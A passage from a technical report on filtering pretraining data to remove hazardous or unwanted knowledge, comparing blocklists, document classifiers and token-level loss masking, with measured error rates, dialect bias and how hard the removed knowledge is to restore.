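Many words have more than one meaning, and even a technical term can appear in a document about something else. The documents that the two-stage *Deep Ignorance* filter removed from the annealing data include a report on oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament canceled because of COVID-19, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The classifier misclassified all three, but it ran only on documents that the blocklist had flagged. The programmer's question must therefore have matched the biology list, probably because it contained words or abbreviations with a second meaning in computing.

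Such errors were especially common in text from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, where O'Brien and colleagues judged most of the documents they checked to be false positives. The blocklist alone also removed far more StackExchange text than the two-stage filter did, which suggests that the classifier cleared many of the documents the blocklist had flagged there.

The C4 list shows how such errors can affect some groups more than others. The list was first used to keep offensive words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions, where wrongly blocking a word does little harm. When C4 used it to filter documents, a single match removed the whole document. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary and found that only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other clusters covered science, medicine,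 law and politics.

The removal rates also differed sharply by dialect. Dodge and colleagues used a model trained on 60 million tweets to assign each document its most likely variety of English:

| Variety of English | Documents removed by the C4 list |
|---|---:|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Some of the removed documents were probably obscene or hateful, so these figures are not false-positive rates. A dialect model built for tweets may also make mistakes on longer web pages. The differences are still too large to ignore. After all the filters, only 0.07% of the documents in C4 were in African American English, so a model trained on C4 is likely to handle the dialect poorly.

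Dodge and colleagues also found that the blocklist was more likely to remove documents mentioning sexual orientation than those mentioning race or ethnicity. In a small manual sample of removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build web corpora at all.

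Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested the same list on five newer samples of about 100,000 English documents each, from an August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. They found the names of real people in the text and linked them to records of their gender and origin. They flagged individual sentences, which is milder than C4's removal of whole documents. The list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, compared with 3% for women and 1.6% for men of postcolonial origin.

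Part of this gap comes from the content the list was meant to catch. Among Western women, the occupation the filters removed most often was pornographic actor. But word lists can also be crude. One of the five most frequent matches from the C4 list is "dick", which is also a common short form of Richard. A second list, built from hate speech terms, often matched "married to" and "of white".

The two lists also flagged different kinds of harm. The most frequent matches on the C4 list were sexual, while those on the second list mostly concerned race and misogyny. Using both would cover more types of harm, but it would also combine their false positives.

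Replacing the list with a classifier may not solve the problem. One of the toxicity classifiers in the study removed only 0.9% of mentions of Western women and 0.3% of mentions of Western men, so it deleted much less text than the list but had a larger relative gap. Developers should therefore check any filter's removal rates by dialect and group. Outsiders can rarely do this, because most of the 55 technical reports that Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed did not include the code needed to repeat the filtering.

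### Hazardous text that does not contain them

A blocklist also misses the same content written in different characters. The simplest case is text in another language. A list taken from English papers will match some Latin species names and international abbreviations in a French or Chinese document, but few of the ordinary technical words. Translating the list helps, but each translated term needs its own check for other meanings. For example, the German word for poison, "Gift", would flag English pages about presents.

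Misspellings cause similar errors. They are common in scanned documents, because the software that converts images to text misspells words and sometimes drops them. Dodge and colleagues found that Google's patent site was the largest single source of tokens in C4, and that many of its patents were scans. Some older foreign patents had also been machine-translated after scanning, which can change technical terms again.

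Scanning errors matter less when a document repeats its terms often. If scanning damages one term in ten, a rule that requires two matches has a 19% chance of missing a page with exactly two blocklist terms, but it will almost certainly still catch a paper with ten. The risk is therefore greater for short extracts, such as a single page from a manual.

Paraphrase is harder to fix because no list can include every way of describing something. Dodge and colleagues note that people can express hateful or sexual content through insinuation, without any of the usual words. They also note that the same word can be an insult from one speaker and friendly from another, so adding terms would not resolve those cases.

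Technical biology is probably easier to catch, because a laboratory protocol is hard to explain without naming the organisms, materials and methods. A plain-language explanation of the underlying idea could still pass. The 98% recall figure is weak evidence about this risk, because the lectures and articles in the test came from a model instructed to keep all the technical terms. A better test would be to have experts explain the same material in everyday language, then count how many of their explanations the blocklist flags.

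## Training a small document classifier

A classifier learns from labeled examples which combinations of words tend to indicate target content. Unlike a blocklist, it can clear a news story full of listed terms and flag a page that contains none of them. Most classifiers first turn the text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and then calculate a score from it. The main families of classifiers differ in the first step, which uses nearly all of the compute.

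### How each family turns text into a score

The cheapest family is fastText, named after an open-source tool. It keeps a learned vector for each word and, if the developer wants, for each pair of neighboring words. To score a document, it averages the vectors of all the words and pairs, then applies a linear layer, which is a weighted sum:

average = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) ÷ n

score = σ(w · average + b)

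Here v₁ to vₙ are the vectors, w is a list of learned weights, and b is a learned constant. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, which developers treat as a probability. Including word pairs gives "dirty bomb" its own vector, separate from those for "dirty" and "bomb". Otherwise fastText ignores word order, so shuffling the sentences on a page barely changes the page's score. Averaging also dilutes short passages. For example, 200 hazardous words in a 5,000-word report contribute only about 4% of the average.

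The next family of classifiers puts a linear head on an embedding model, a neural network that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The developer trains only the head, using the same formula with the document's embedding in place of the average. If the labels are grades, the developer can drop σ and fit a linear regression. Running the embedding model takes far more compute than running the head, but the developer can store the embeddings and later train heads for other targets without embedding the corpus again.

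Encoders such as BERT and ModernBERT represent each word using the words on both sides of it. Fine-tuning an encoder adjusts all its parameters along with the classification head, so its vectors change to emphasize the features that distinguish target content from harmless text. This usually improves accuracy, but makes the vectors less useful for other targets.

A small language model can do the same job by predicting a label after the document. The developer fine-tunes it on labeled examples and compares the probabilities it gives to the two possible answers:

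score = P("harmful") ÷ (P("harmful") + P("harmless"))

Such a model can also output several labels at once. *propella-1* (2026) describes small models that output a compact record of many properties for each document.

A large prompted model needs no training. The prompt contains the definition and the document, and the model answers with a label or a grade. The definition adds tokens to process in every call unless the software can reuse earlier calculations for it, and any reasoning the model writes adds more.

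The last family compares the losses of two language models on the same document. One is an ordinary base model, and the other, called a canary model, specializes in hazardous text. Chen and colleagues describe the comparison in words, but it amounts to this:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)

score = loss of base model − loss of canary model

The subtraction matters because a low loss alone may only mean that the text is repetitive or simple. If the base model has a loss of 2.5 on a laboratory protocol and the canary model has a loss of 2.1, the protocol scores 0.4. A cake recipe on which both models have a loss of 1.9 scores zero, even though it is easier for both to predict.

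The table gives the approximate compute for each family. All the figures except fastText's come from the rule of 2 × N FLOP per token.

| Family | Typical size | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---:|
| fastText | 256-number vectors, sequences of up to three words | about 10³ |
| Head on an embedding model | 100–300 million parameters | 2–6 × 10⁸ |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 150–400 million parameters | 3–8 × 10⁸ |
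| Small fine-tuned language model | 0.5–4 billion parameters | 1–8 × 10⁹ |
| Large prompted model | 70 billion parameters | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Loss difference | two models of 70 billion parameters | 2.8 × 10¹¹ |

### Anthropic's comparison

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic compared four of these families on their synthetic test set of answers to WMDP and MMLU questions. They tested a small fine-tuned language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two prompts, a fastText classifier with word pairs, and two versions of the loss difference. They made the canary model for one version by fine-tuning a base model on harmful documents, and for the other by putting harmful documents in the prompt of a model without safety training.

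Larger models did not always make better classifiers. The small fine-tuned model, which was much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, had an F1 score of 0.94, close to the 0.96 of the better Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompt. The loss-difference classifiers ranked below both, although they ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The team chose the fine-tuned model because Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole corpus. If each classifier's precision equaled its recall, the small model would miss 6% of the target content and Sonnet would miss 4%. A model 50 times as large needs about 50 times the compute per token, which is a lot for a gain of two percentage points in recall.

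The test set was probably also too easy. It included few of the near misses that make filtering hard, and different versions of Claude wrote the harmful and harmless documents, so a classifier could have gained accuracy by recognizing each version's style.

The results on real data are better evidence for the choice. Chen and colleagues read a sample of the documents the fine-tuned model had flagged and found that the sample matched the intended target, but they give no error rate. A language model trained on the filtered corpus lost about a third of its above-chance accuracy on WMDP questions, with no significant drop on the harmless tests.

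Other classifiers have done much worse on web text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an audit of a safety classifier that graded web documents by severity. Of 975 documents with the most severe grade, the audit confirmed only 2.7% as severe and found 61% to be benign. The misgraded documents were typically domain registration records, search-engine spam, source code, and chemical safety data sheets. Pages like these are good candidates for the harmless examples in a training set, because a collection of biology papers contains almost none of them.

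### Long documents and the highest-scoring chunk

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT-large, an encoder with about 400 million parameters, in one pass over their labeled training set. In early experiments, it outperformed BERT and SciBERT, a version of BERT for scientific text. They think this is probably because its context window holds 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 for BERT.

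Some documents are longer than that window, so the filter splits them into chunks and scores each one. It flags the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold, which is the same as using the document's maximum chunk score. This rule keeps a hazardous methods section from disappearing into an otherwise ordinary report. But each extra chunk is another chance for a mistake. If the classifier wrongly flags a share f of harmless chunks, and its mistakes are independent, then the chance of wrongly flagging a harmless document with k chunks is:

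1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With f at 1%, document length and chunk size have a large effect:

| Harmless document | Chunks of 512 tokens | Chance of a false flag | Chunks of 8,192 tokens | Chance of a false flag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Web page, 500 tokens | 1 | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| Article, 6,000 tokens | 12 | 11% | 1 | 1% |
| Book, 100,000 tokens | 196 | 86% | 13 | 12% |

The real increase is probably smaller, because chunks of one document share a subject and style, so the classifier tends to get them all right or all wrong. Longer chunks may also have a different error rate from shorter ones. Even so, a developer who measures false positives only on short pages will underestimate how many books and reports the filter removes.

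There are several ways to limit the problem, and each has a cost:

- The developer can use a stricter threshold for long documents. To bring the 12-chunk article back to a 1% chance, the false-positive rate per chunk would have to fall to about 0.08%, and the filter would miss more hazardous chunks.
- Requiring two flagged chunks in any document with several would cut the article's chance from 11% to about 0.6%. The filter would then miss a document whose hazardous material fits in one chunk.
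- Averaging the chunk scores avoids the increase but brings back dilution. One chunk with a score of 0.95 and eleven with 0.01 average only 0.09.

O'Brien and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0105, so one chunk with an estimated probability just above 1% was enough to remove a document. They deliberately erred toward removing too much, and the filter removed about 5% of the annealing documents. The long window limited the effect of using each document's highest chunk score. Their pretraining documents average about 1,200 tokens, so most would fit in a single chunk if the chunks fill the window.

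Chunking also means that the classifier must judge parts of a document, such as a reference list or an acknowledgments page, after training on labels for whole documents. A developer who plans to use chunks should label some of them individually, including harmless chunks from hazardous papers.

Some developers avoid splitting documents into chunks by scoring only the beginning of each one. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, used the first 512 tokens and assumed they represented the rest. Whether this works depends on the target. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) compared a classifier on 512-token embeddings with a 500-million-parameter language model. The embedding classifier's accuracy was 2.1% lower for timeliness, which the opening paragraphs often reveal, but 17.4% lower for document type, which depends on the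 full text. Hazardous instructions are more like document type, because a paper can have a harmless introduction and a dangerous methods section.

### What open quality filters have shown

Most public evidence about classifiers at this scale comes from filters that select high-quality text. Developers usually judge these filters by training a language model on the selected text and measuring the model's benchmark scores. A quality filter can therefore succeed even if it misclassifies many documents, but that many errors would be unacceptable in a filter for weapons-related biology.

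FineWeb-Edu's classifier is a linear regression head on an embedding model. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B score 460,000 random web pages for educational quality from 0 to 5, adding points for each criterion a page met. Their prompt focused on grade-school and middle-school knowledge because the model might otherwise have favored highly technical pages. They trained the classifier on 410,000 of the scored pages and kept the other 50,000 for validation.

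FineWeb-Edu rounds the regression's output to a whole-number grade and keeps pages graded 3 or higher. At that threshold, the classifier had an F1 score of 82% on the validation pages, measured against Llama's grades. Classifying FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 GPU-hours, and the filter kept 1.3 trillion of them. A model trained on the filtered text scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, a test of school science, compared with 33% and 46% for a model trained on unfiltered FineWeb.

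*DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper behind the DCLM corpus, used fastText instead. Its training set had about 400,000 documents, half of them positive examples and half random web pages. The positive examples were instruction-and-answer data from a collection called OpenHermes 2.5 and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The final filter kept the 10% of documents with the highest scores. The paper compared several filters by training a model with about 1 billion parameters on each selection:

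| Filter | Average score on core benchmarks |
|---|---:|
| No quality classifier | 27.5 |
| Linear classifier on embeddings | 27.2 |
| Prompted language model | 28.6 |
| Lowest loss under a small language model | 29.0 |
| fastText | 30.2 |

The choice of positive examples mattered at least as much as the method. In larger experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, fastText scored 41.0 when the positive examples were the instruction data and forum posts, but only 35.7 when they were Wikipedia pages. The variation in scores between identical training runs could not be fully measured, so small differences in either comparison may be noise.

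The classifier may also have learned unintended patterns from these examples. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained fastText in the same way and suggests that the classifier learned to treat question-and-answer formatting as a sign of high quality and news articles as poor text. The paper promotes a rival method, but the risk is plausible and also applies to hazard filters. If all the hazardous examples are scientific papers, the easiest pattern for fastText to learn is scientific writing.

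*MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a pair of small language models and explains why their developers chose fastText. The developers accept that classifiers built from language models generally perform well, but they found fastText competitive under certain conditions and much cheaper to run, which also let them test new versions of the filter more often. They estimate that scoring 15 trillion tokens takes about 6,000 GPU-hours with a classifier based on a language model, or less than 1,000 hours with fastText on one server with 80 CPUs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second amounts to as many as 80,000 CPU-hours. On 64 GPUs, the classifier based on a language model would finish sooner. The main advantage of fastText is that it leaves the GPUs free for training.

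In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe the same filter in more detail. They trained fastText on 600,000 examples, half positive and half negative, after converting the text to lowercase and removing accents. To choose the positive examples, they took a partly trained model, continued its training on a mixture with 30% candidate text, and measured whether its benchmark scores rose. Each test took about 110 GPU-hours, compared with 1,200 for training a new model on 100 billion tokens.

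Models trained on the English text that this filter selected averaged 45.9 on nine benchmarks, compared with 44.6 for FineWeb-Edu and 42.3 for unfiltered FineWeb. The two filters learned from different examples, so this doesn't show that fastText is the better kind of classifier. The positive examples for Wang's filter included pages that Llama 3 had graded highly for FineWeb-Edu. The team also retrained the classifier on its own predictions, but only the first round helped, and later rounds sometimes made the models trained on the filtered text worse. They concluded that the choice of starting examples matters more than repeated refinement.

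### Comparisons on the same labels

A fair comparison of classifier families trains each one on the same labeled examples, as Messmer and colleagues did for Chinese, German, French, Arabic and Danish. They compared fastText with a small neural network that takes embeddings from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, as input. They then trained 1-billion-parameter language models on the text each filter selected. The embedding classifier had an average rank of 4.35 across benchmarks and languages (lower is better), compared with 7.17 for fastText and 8.72 for unfiltered text.

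This is the opposite of the *DataComp-LM* result, where a classifier on embeddings did worse than no classifier. Messmer's classifier had a hidden layer, while the one in *DataComp-LM* was linear. The embedding models, languages and training examples also differed. Neither result shows which family is better in general. Messmer and colleagues still consider fastText promising when compute is scarce.

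Which classifier performs better can depend on the number of labels. In *MoganBert-TR*, Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026) built a quality filter for Turkish web text, starting with about 6,000 documents that a language model had graded from 0 to 5. A fine-tuned Turkish BERT matched the exact grade for 70.7% of the validation documents, compared with about 54% for fastText. But BERT processed only about 97 documents per second, which was too slow for the full corpus.

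They then used BERT as a second teacher, producing about 480,000 keep-or-discard labels, and trained a new fastText classifier on them. The new classifier agreed with BERT on 94.4% of a new batch and processed about 8,880 documents per second, roughly 90 times as many as BERT. The 94.4% measures agreement with BERT, not accuracy, and it isn't comparable with the earlier 54% because choosing between two labels is easier than matching six grades. But the method is useful for any target, because a slow classifier can label far more examples than a developer could afford to label with a large model.

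Very simple methods can be enough to classify documents by topic. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) tested Naive Bayes, an old method that relies on word frequencies, on sorting news articles by subject. It reached 89.1% accuracy, compared with 90.6% for a small fine-tuned encoder and 89.0% for a prompted model with 27 billion parameters. Naive Bayes needed around 10,000 labels to match the prompted model. On classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative, the prompted model reached 98.0% without any labels, compared with 88.2% for Naive Bayes. The paper warns that the prompted model may have seen those reviews in training, and Naive Bayes was more accurate on a dataset the model was less likely to have seen.

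*Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) compared classifiers on a less obvious target, posts by people with anxiety:

| Classifier | F1 score for anxiety |
|---|---:|
| Word frequencies | 0.781 |
| Prompted GPT-5.6-luna | 0.806 |
| Fine-tuned language model, 3 billion parameters | 0.812 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.824 |
| Prompted Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.846 |

The fine-tuned language model did slightly worse than BERT despite being much larger. BERT also relied on keywords more than its score suggests. When the researchers deleted diagnostic terms from the posts, its F1 score fell to 0.694. A developer can test a hazard classifier the same way by removing the blocklist terms from some test documents and measuring how much recall falls.

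Encoders are also usually much faster than language models. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), ModernBERT-base processed about 93 texts per second, compared with about 1 to 5 for most of the fine-tuned language models. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports 0.02 seconds per text for a fine-tuned encoder and 0.6 to 1.4 seconds for most prompted models, which makes the encoder 30 to 70 times faster.

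Speed also depends heavily on how the developer runs the model. The 4-billion-parameter version of *propella-1* processed 27 full documents per second on one H100 GPU, using software that handled many requests at once. A developer should therefore measure each candidate's speed on the hardware and documents they will use before ruling it out as too slow.

### Which family suits which target

- For a topic or page type with its own vocabulary, fastText is a sensible first choice if the developer has at least 10,000 or so labels.
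- For several properties at once, or a definition that may change, heads on stored embeddings save repeated passes over the corpus. They work best when the opening of a document reveals the property.
- For technical hazards, where harmless papers use the same terms, a fine-tuned encoder with a long window is the strongest default. Long documents need chunks and a separate check of their false-positive rate.
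- For a target that depends on intent or on many written exceptions, a small fine-tuned language model is worth testing against an encoder. It should be clearly more accurate on real web pages to justify the extra compute.
- For a target with few labels, a large prompted model is most useful as a teacher for one of the smaller classifiers.

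## Classifying tokens instead of whole documents

A document classifier gives each document a single score. If a long travel article contains two paragraphs about treating malaria, a developer who wants to keep medical knowledge out of a model must either discard the whole article or train on those paragraphs. In January 2026, Rathi and Radford tested a method that scores each token separately and hides only those about the unwanted topic.

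They removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They wanted a model that had little medical knowledge but still had knowledge of biology, the most closely related field, much as a biosecurity filter should spare ordinary virology research. They defined medicine to include symptoms, treatments, medical devices, human physiology and disease, but not psychology, public health, wellness advice or nonmedical genetics. They trained on FineWeb-Edu because, in early tests, even their largest models did poorly on medical questions after training on ordinary FineWeb.

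### Why single tokens matter

A model can pick up an ability from short passages in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which learned some basic French from English pages that occasionally quoted a French sentence.

Medical text is scattered in a similar way. The paper's token classifier finds no medical tokens in only about 23% of documents, while 37% are more than 10% medical. The remaining 40% or so contain a little medical text, so a document filter must either keep that text or discard a much larger amount of harmless text with it. The paper's document classifier flags 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in them are medical. Removing these documents therefore discards as much harmless text as medical text, and leaves the medical passages in all the documents that weren't flagged.

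Scoring tokens also means that a mistake loses only a word or a phrase, whereas in document-level filtering one wrongly flagged chunk can remove a whole book.

### Getting labels from a sparse autoencoder

A teacher model can easily label a document, but labeling every token in it is harder. Rathi and Radford derived their token labels from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. Each feature tends to respond to one recognizable subject, so the features active on a token roughly describe what it is about.

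The labeling had four steps:

1. They took an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for Google's Gemma 2 9B. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the description was medical.
2. They scored how well the descriptions fitted the features and discarded the poor ones. This left 600 medical features.
3. They labeled a token as medical if at least two of these features were at least four standard deviations above their average activation.
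4. They also labeled any token next to a medical one if at least one medical feature was active on it, however weakly. They repeated this step until no more labels changed.

The third step requires two features because some features are very broad. For example, one responds to health information in general and could also be active on ordinary biochemistry. The fourth step turns isolated keywords into phrases. In "insert the catheter", "catheter" is obviously medical, but the instruction is the whole phrase.

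Rathi and Radford chose these settings mostly by looking at the results, and the labels still contain errors. A developer applying the method to another subject would have to choose new settings and would need an autoencoder with enough features for that subject. Such an autoencoder may not exist for a narrow field such as virus engineering.

### Training a small two-directional classifier

Running a 9-billion-parameter model and its autoencoder over a whole corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used them to label a sample and trained a smaller classifier on the labels. The sample came from 128,000 documents, roughly three-quarters of them academic papers and the rest web pages. The training set had 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical.

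The classifier needs context from both sides of a token, because "virus" may refer to an infection or to malicious software, and the words that show which is meant may come later. An ordinary language model represents each token using only the text before it. Rathi and Radford therefore trained two small language models, one that reads forward and one that reads backward, and joined their vectors for each token. A linear probe, like the linear head on an embedding model, turns the joined vectors into a score. They trained only the probe on the medical labels. Fine-tuning the two language models might have let the classifier learn accidental patterns in noisy labels.

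| Model under the probe | F1, validation set | F1, test set |
|---|---:|---:|
| ModernBERT-large, 395 million parameters | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| Small encoder trained on FineWeb-Edu, 65 million | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| Two-directional, 61 million | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| Same size, with half its training text from PubMed | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Two-directional, 113 million | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| Two-directional, 224 million (final) | 0.856 | 0.894 |

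The validation set has the same mixture of papers and web pages as the training set, while the test set has only web pages. Adding PubMed text raised the validation score and slightly lowered the test score, so its benefit for a web corpus is doubtful.

Rathi and Radford conclude that small models trained for the task beat large general ones. The best evidence for this is their 61-million version, which scores far higher than ModernBERT-large even though its two models, with 61 million parameters each, together have less than a third as many parameters. The final version is weaker evidence because, if it is named the same way, it has about 450 million parameters, more than ModernBERT-large. They also tested ModernBERT-large only with a probe. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned all of its parameters for *Deep Ignorance*, and doing the same here might have narrowed the gap.

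Rathi and Radford set each classifier in the table to flag exactly 20% of tokens, then trained language models on the filtered text. More accurate classifiers generally gave a better balance between removing the models' medical capabilities and keeping their other capabilities.

They also trained a document classifier on the same 224-million-parameter base, with labels from Claude Sonnet 4. Its F1 score of 0.941 is not directly comparable to the token classifier's 0.894, because it measures agreement with Claude's labels on whole pages, while the token classifier's score measures agreement with the autoencoder's labels on single tokens.

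A document filter scores much lower when evaluated on individual tokens. Only half the tokens in the documents it flags are medical, so its token-level precision is about 50%. Even if it caught every medical token, its F1 score would be only about 0.67.

Even two document scores for the same subject can differ widely. *DETER*, which uses nearly the same definition of medicine, reports an F1 score of 0.78 for its document classifier on randomly chosen FineWeb-Edu pages. This is a reason not to expect 0.941 on another corpus, but it doesn't show that the 0.941 is wrong, because the classifier and the teacher were both different.

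### Loss masking in practice

Once each token has a label, training needs only a small change. Let mᵢ be 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. The masked loss can then take this form:

loss = −Σ mᵢ × log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) ÷ Σ mᵢ

Suppose the classifier flags "insert the catheter" in the sentence "The nurse will insert the catheter before lunch." With loss masking, the model still reads those three words when it predicts "before", but it isn't trained to predict them. In the stricter version, which Rathi and Radford call removal, the model reads "The nurse will", three copies of a special hidden token, and then "before lunch". It isn't trained to predict the hidden tokens either.

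Neither version reduces the compute needed to train on each token, because the model still processes every position. Token-level decisions also take more storage than document-level ones. For a corpus of 17 trillion tokens in 24 billion documents, storing one yes-or-no decision per document takes about 3 gigabytes, while storing one per token takes about 2 terabytes. Storing a one-byte score for each token, so that the developer can change the threshold later, takes 17 terabytes.

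The labels must also line up with the final model's tokens. Rathi and Radford had to transfer their labels from Gemma's tokenizer to a different one, and they flagged a new token if any part of it overlapped a token labeled medical. A developer who may change tokenizers could store the character positions of flagged text instead of token labels.

Masking should begin at the start of pretraining. When Rathi and Radford delayed it until 40% of the way through, it became about ten times less effective. A developer who classifies only the annealing data would probably benefit much less.

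Loss masking has also worked in a much larger model, where it was used for a purpose other than removing knowledge. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model whose training text contained an invented marker token. The researchers masked the loss wherever the marker was the next token, so the model learned to respond to the marker without learning to write it. After further training on risky advice, this model was markedly safer than an otherwise identical one trained without the mask. The researchers don't know why the mask made such a difference.

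### How much medicine the models lost

Rathi and Radford first compared token filtering with document filtering on models with 521 million parameters. They varied the thresholds so that each filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, the models trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology text than those trained with document filtering. This is the fairest comparison in the paper because it doesn't depend on either classifier's F1 score.

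They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the compute slowdown, which is how many times as much compute a model trained on filtered text needs to reach the same medical loss as an unfiltered model. To estimate it, they plotted the unfiltered models' medical loss against training compute and used the line to find how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered one. For the largest model, the slowdown was more than 7,000 times with token-level removal and about 30 times with document filtering.

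These slowdowns can be converted to model sizes because Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grew with the square of model size. A slowdown of 30 means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as a 330-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered text. At a slowdown of 7,000, the equivalent unfiltered model has only about 22 million parameters.

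However, the smallest unfiltered model had 61 million parameters and used only about 900 times less compute than the largest. The 7,000 figure therefore seems to depend on extrapolating beyond the trained models. 7,000 is so much larger than 30 that this doesn't change the ranking, but the exact number deserves little weight.

Loss may also exaggerate the effect, since masking changes loss directly. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested their largest models on questions. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Their scores on other subjects barely changed, apart from a slight drop in biology with token filtering.

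In written answers to common health questions, the models trained with token filtering were correct less often than the unfiltered one, by a factor of 10 according to the paper's text and up to 20 according to a figure caption. One model trained with loss masking attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Such answers show that the knowledge is missing, but they would be a serious problem in a public chatbot that didn't also refuse medical questions.

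Medical knowledge was also harder to restore in the models with token filtering. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model's medical loss. They compared the results with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of a subject. Document filtering required 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU, loss masking 3 times as many, and removal 13 times as many. Removal is therefore the stronger choice when the main concern is that someone will train the knowledge back in.

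### What happens when the labels are wrong

The final classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens, and a more difficult subject would probably have more errors. Rathi and Radford tested the effect by flipping some of the classifier's decisions at random. If the classifier has accuracy a and they flip a share r of its decisions, the new error rate is:

error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

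For a classifier with 89% accuracy, flipping 5% of decisions raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Small increases like this made filtering considerably less effective, but further errors did less damage once the error rate was high.

Random flips are an imperfect model of real mistakes. They leave some examples of every medical subject in the training text, while a real classifier might catch nearly all of cardiology and miss most of toxicology. The average error rate wouldn't show this, and if the missed subject were the dangerous one, the filter would leave in most of the text it was mainly meant to remove.

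A poor classifier can still be useful if the developer lowers its threshold to raise recall. When Rathi and Radford did this with loss masking, the larger models had weak medical knowledge but good general knowledge. They explain that such a filter removes nearly all of the target text but only part of the rest, so a large model can learn other subjects from what is left. But aggressive filters made the models worse in all areas, so this approach suits developers with plenty of compute and text.

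The labels can also be coarser than the autoencoder's. Claude Sonnet 4 labeled whole documents or sentences, and each token inherited that label. A 61-million-parameter classifier trained on these labels was only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens. The resulting filters still worked, although the gap widened as the language models grew. Sentence labels from a teacher model are therefore a reasonable place to start for a subject with no suitable autoencoder.

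In the last experiment, a weak classifier using a 13-million-parameter model labeled the training data for a stronger one using the 224-million-parameter model. The strong classifier became more accurate than the weak one when classifying tokens, but was consistently less accurate when classifying documents. Rathi and Radford don't establish why, but scattered mistakes may average out over millions of labeled tokens and not over a much smaller number of documents. For a developer with unreliable labels, this result may matter more than the difference in F1 scores.

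### Later tests and objections

*DETER* provides an independent test with the same medical target and a similar range of model sizes, using the hidden-token version of token filtering. The table shows how many fine-tuning tokens each model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on PubMed papers.

| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | Ratio before rounding |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
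| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 1.26 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 1.51 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 1.50 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 230,000 | 2.16 |

Token filtering was again harder to undo, and its advantage was greatest in the largest model. But the advantage was much smaller than the nearly ninefold one calculated from Rathi and Radford's figures for their 1.8-billion-parameter models. Differences in model size, classifiers and training settings may each explain some of the gap.

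In *DETER*, token filtering also hurt performance on general text and biology more than document filtering did. This doesn't contradict the earlier comparison, because the filters were not set to remove equal amounts of medical knowledge, and token filtering removed more. The general-text test was also somewhat biased against token filtering, because its text came from pages the document classifier had passed, which can contain scattered medical words that only the token filter hides.

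The amounts of text in the table are tiny. At 6,000 tokens per paper, 230,000 tokens is about 38 papers, or 0.001% of the largest model's pretraining data. Matching the loss on PubMed text is probably easier than regaining the ability to answer medical questions, since part of that loss reflects the style of scientific papers. Even so, anyone with the model's weights and some medical text could begin to reverse the filtering very cheaply. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also concludes that retraining can undo filtering at relatively low cost, though its models were trained on protein sequences, not ordinary text.

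In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) object to filtering because it permanently destroys material with legitimate uses. They mark hazardous sentences with a special token instead, then train the model to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and refuse when it is absent. In one experiment, they randomly varied how many of the hazardous answers in the training data were correct. The models that kept more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing dangerous questions without also refusing harmless ones about virology.

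Rathi and Radford found what looks like the opposite. After being trained to refuse health questions, their model whose training data had tokens removed refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of general questions. The model whose training data had whole documents removed refused general questions almost as often as health questions. They suggest that token filtering lets a model separate words it has trained on from words it has not.

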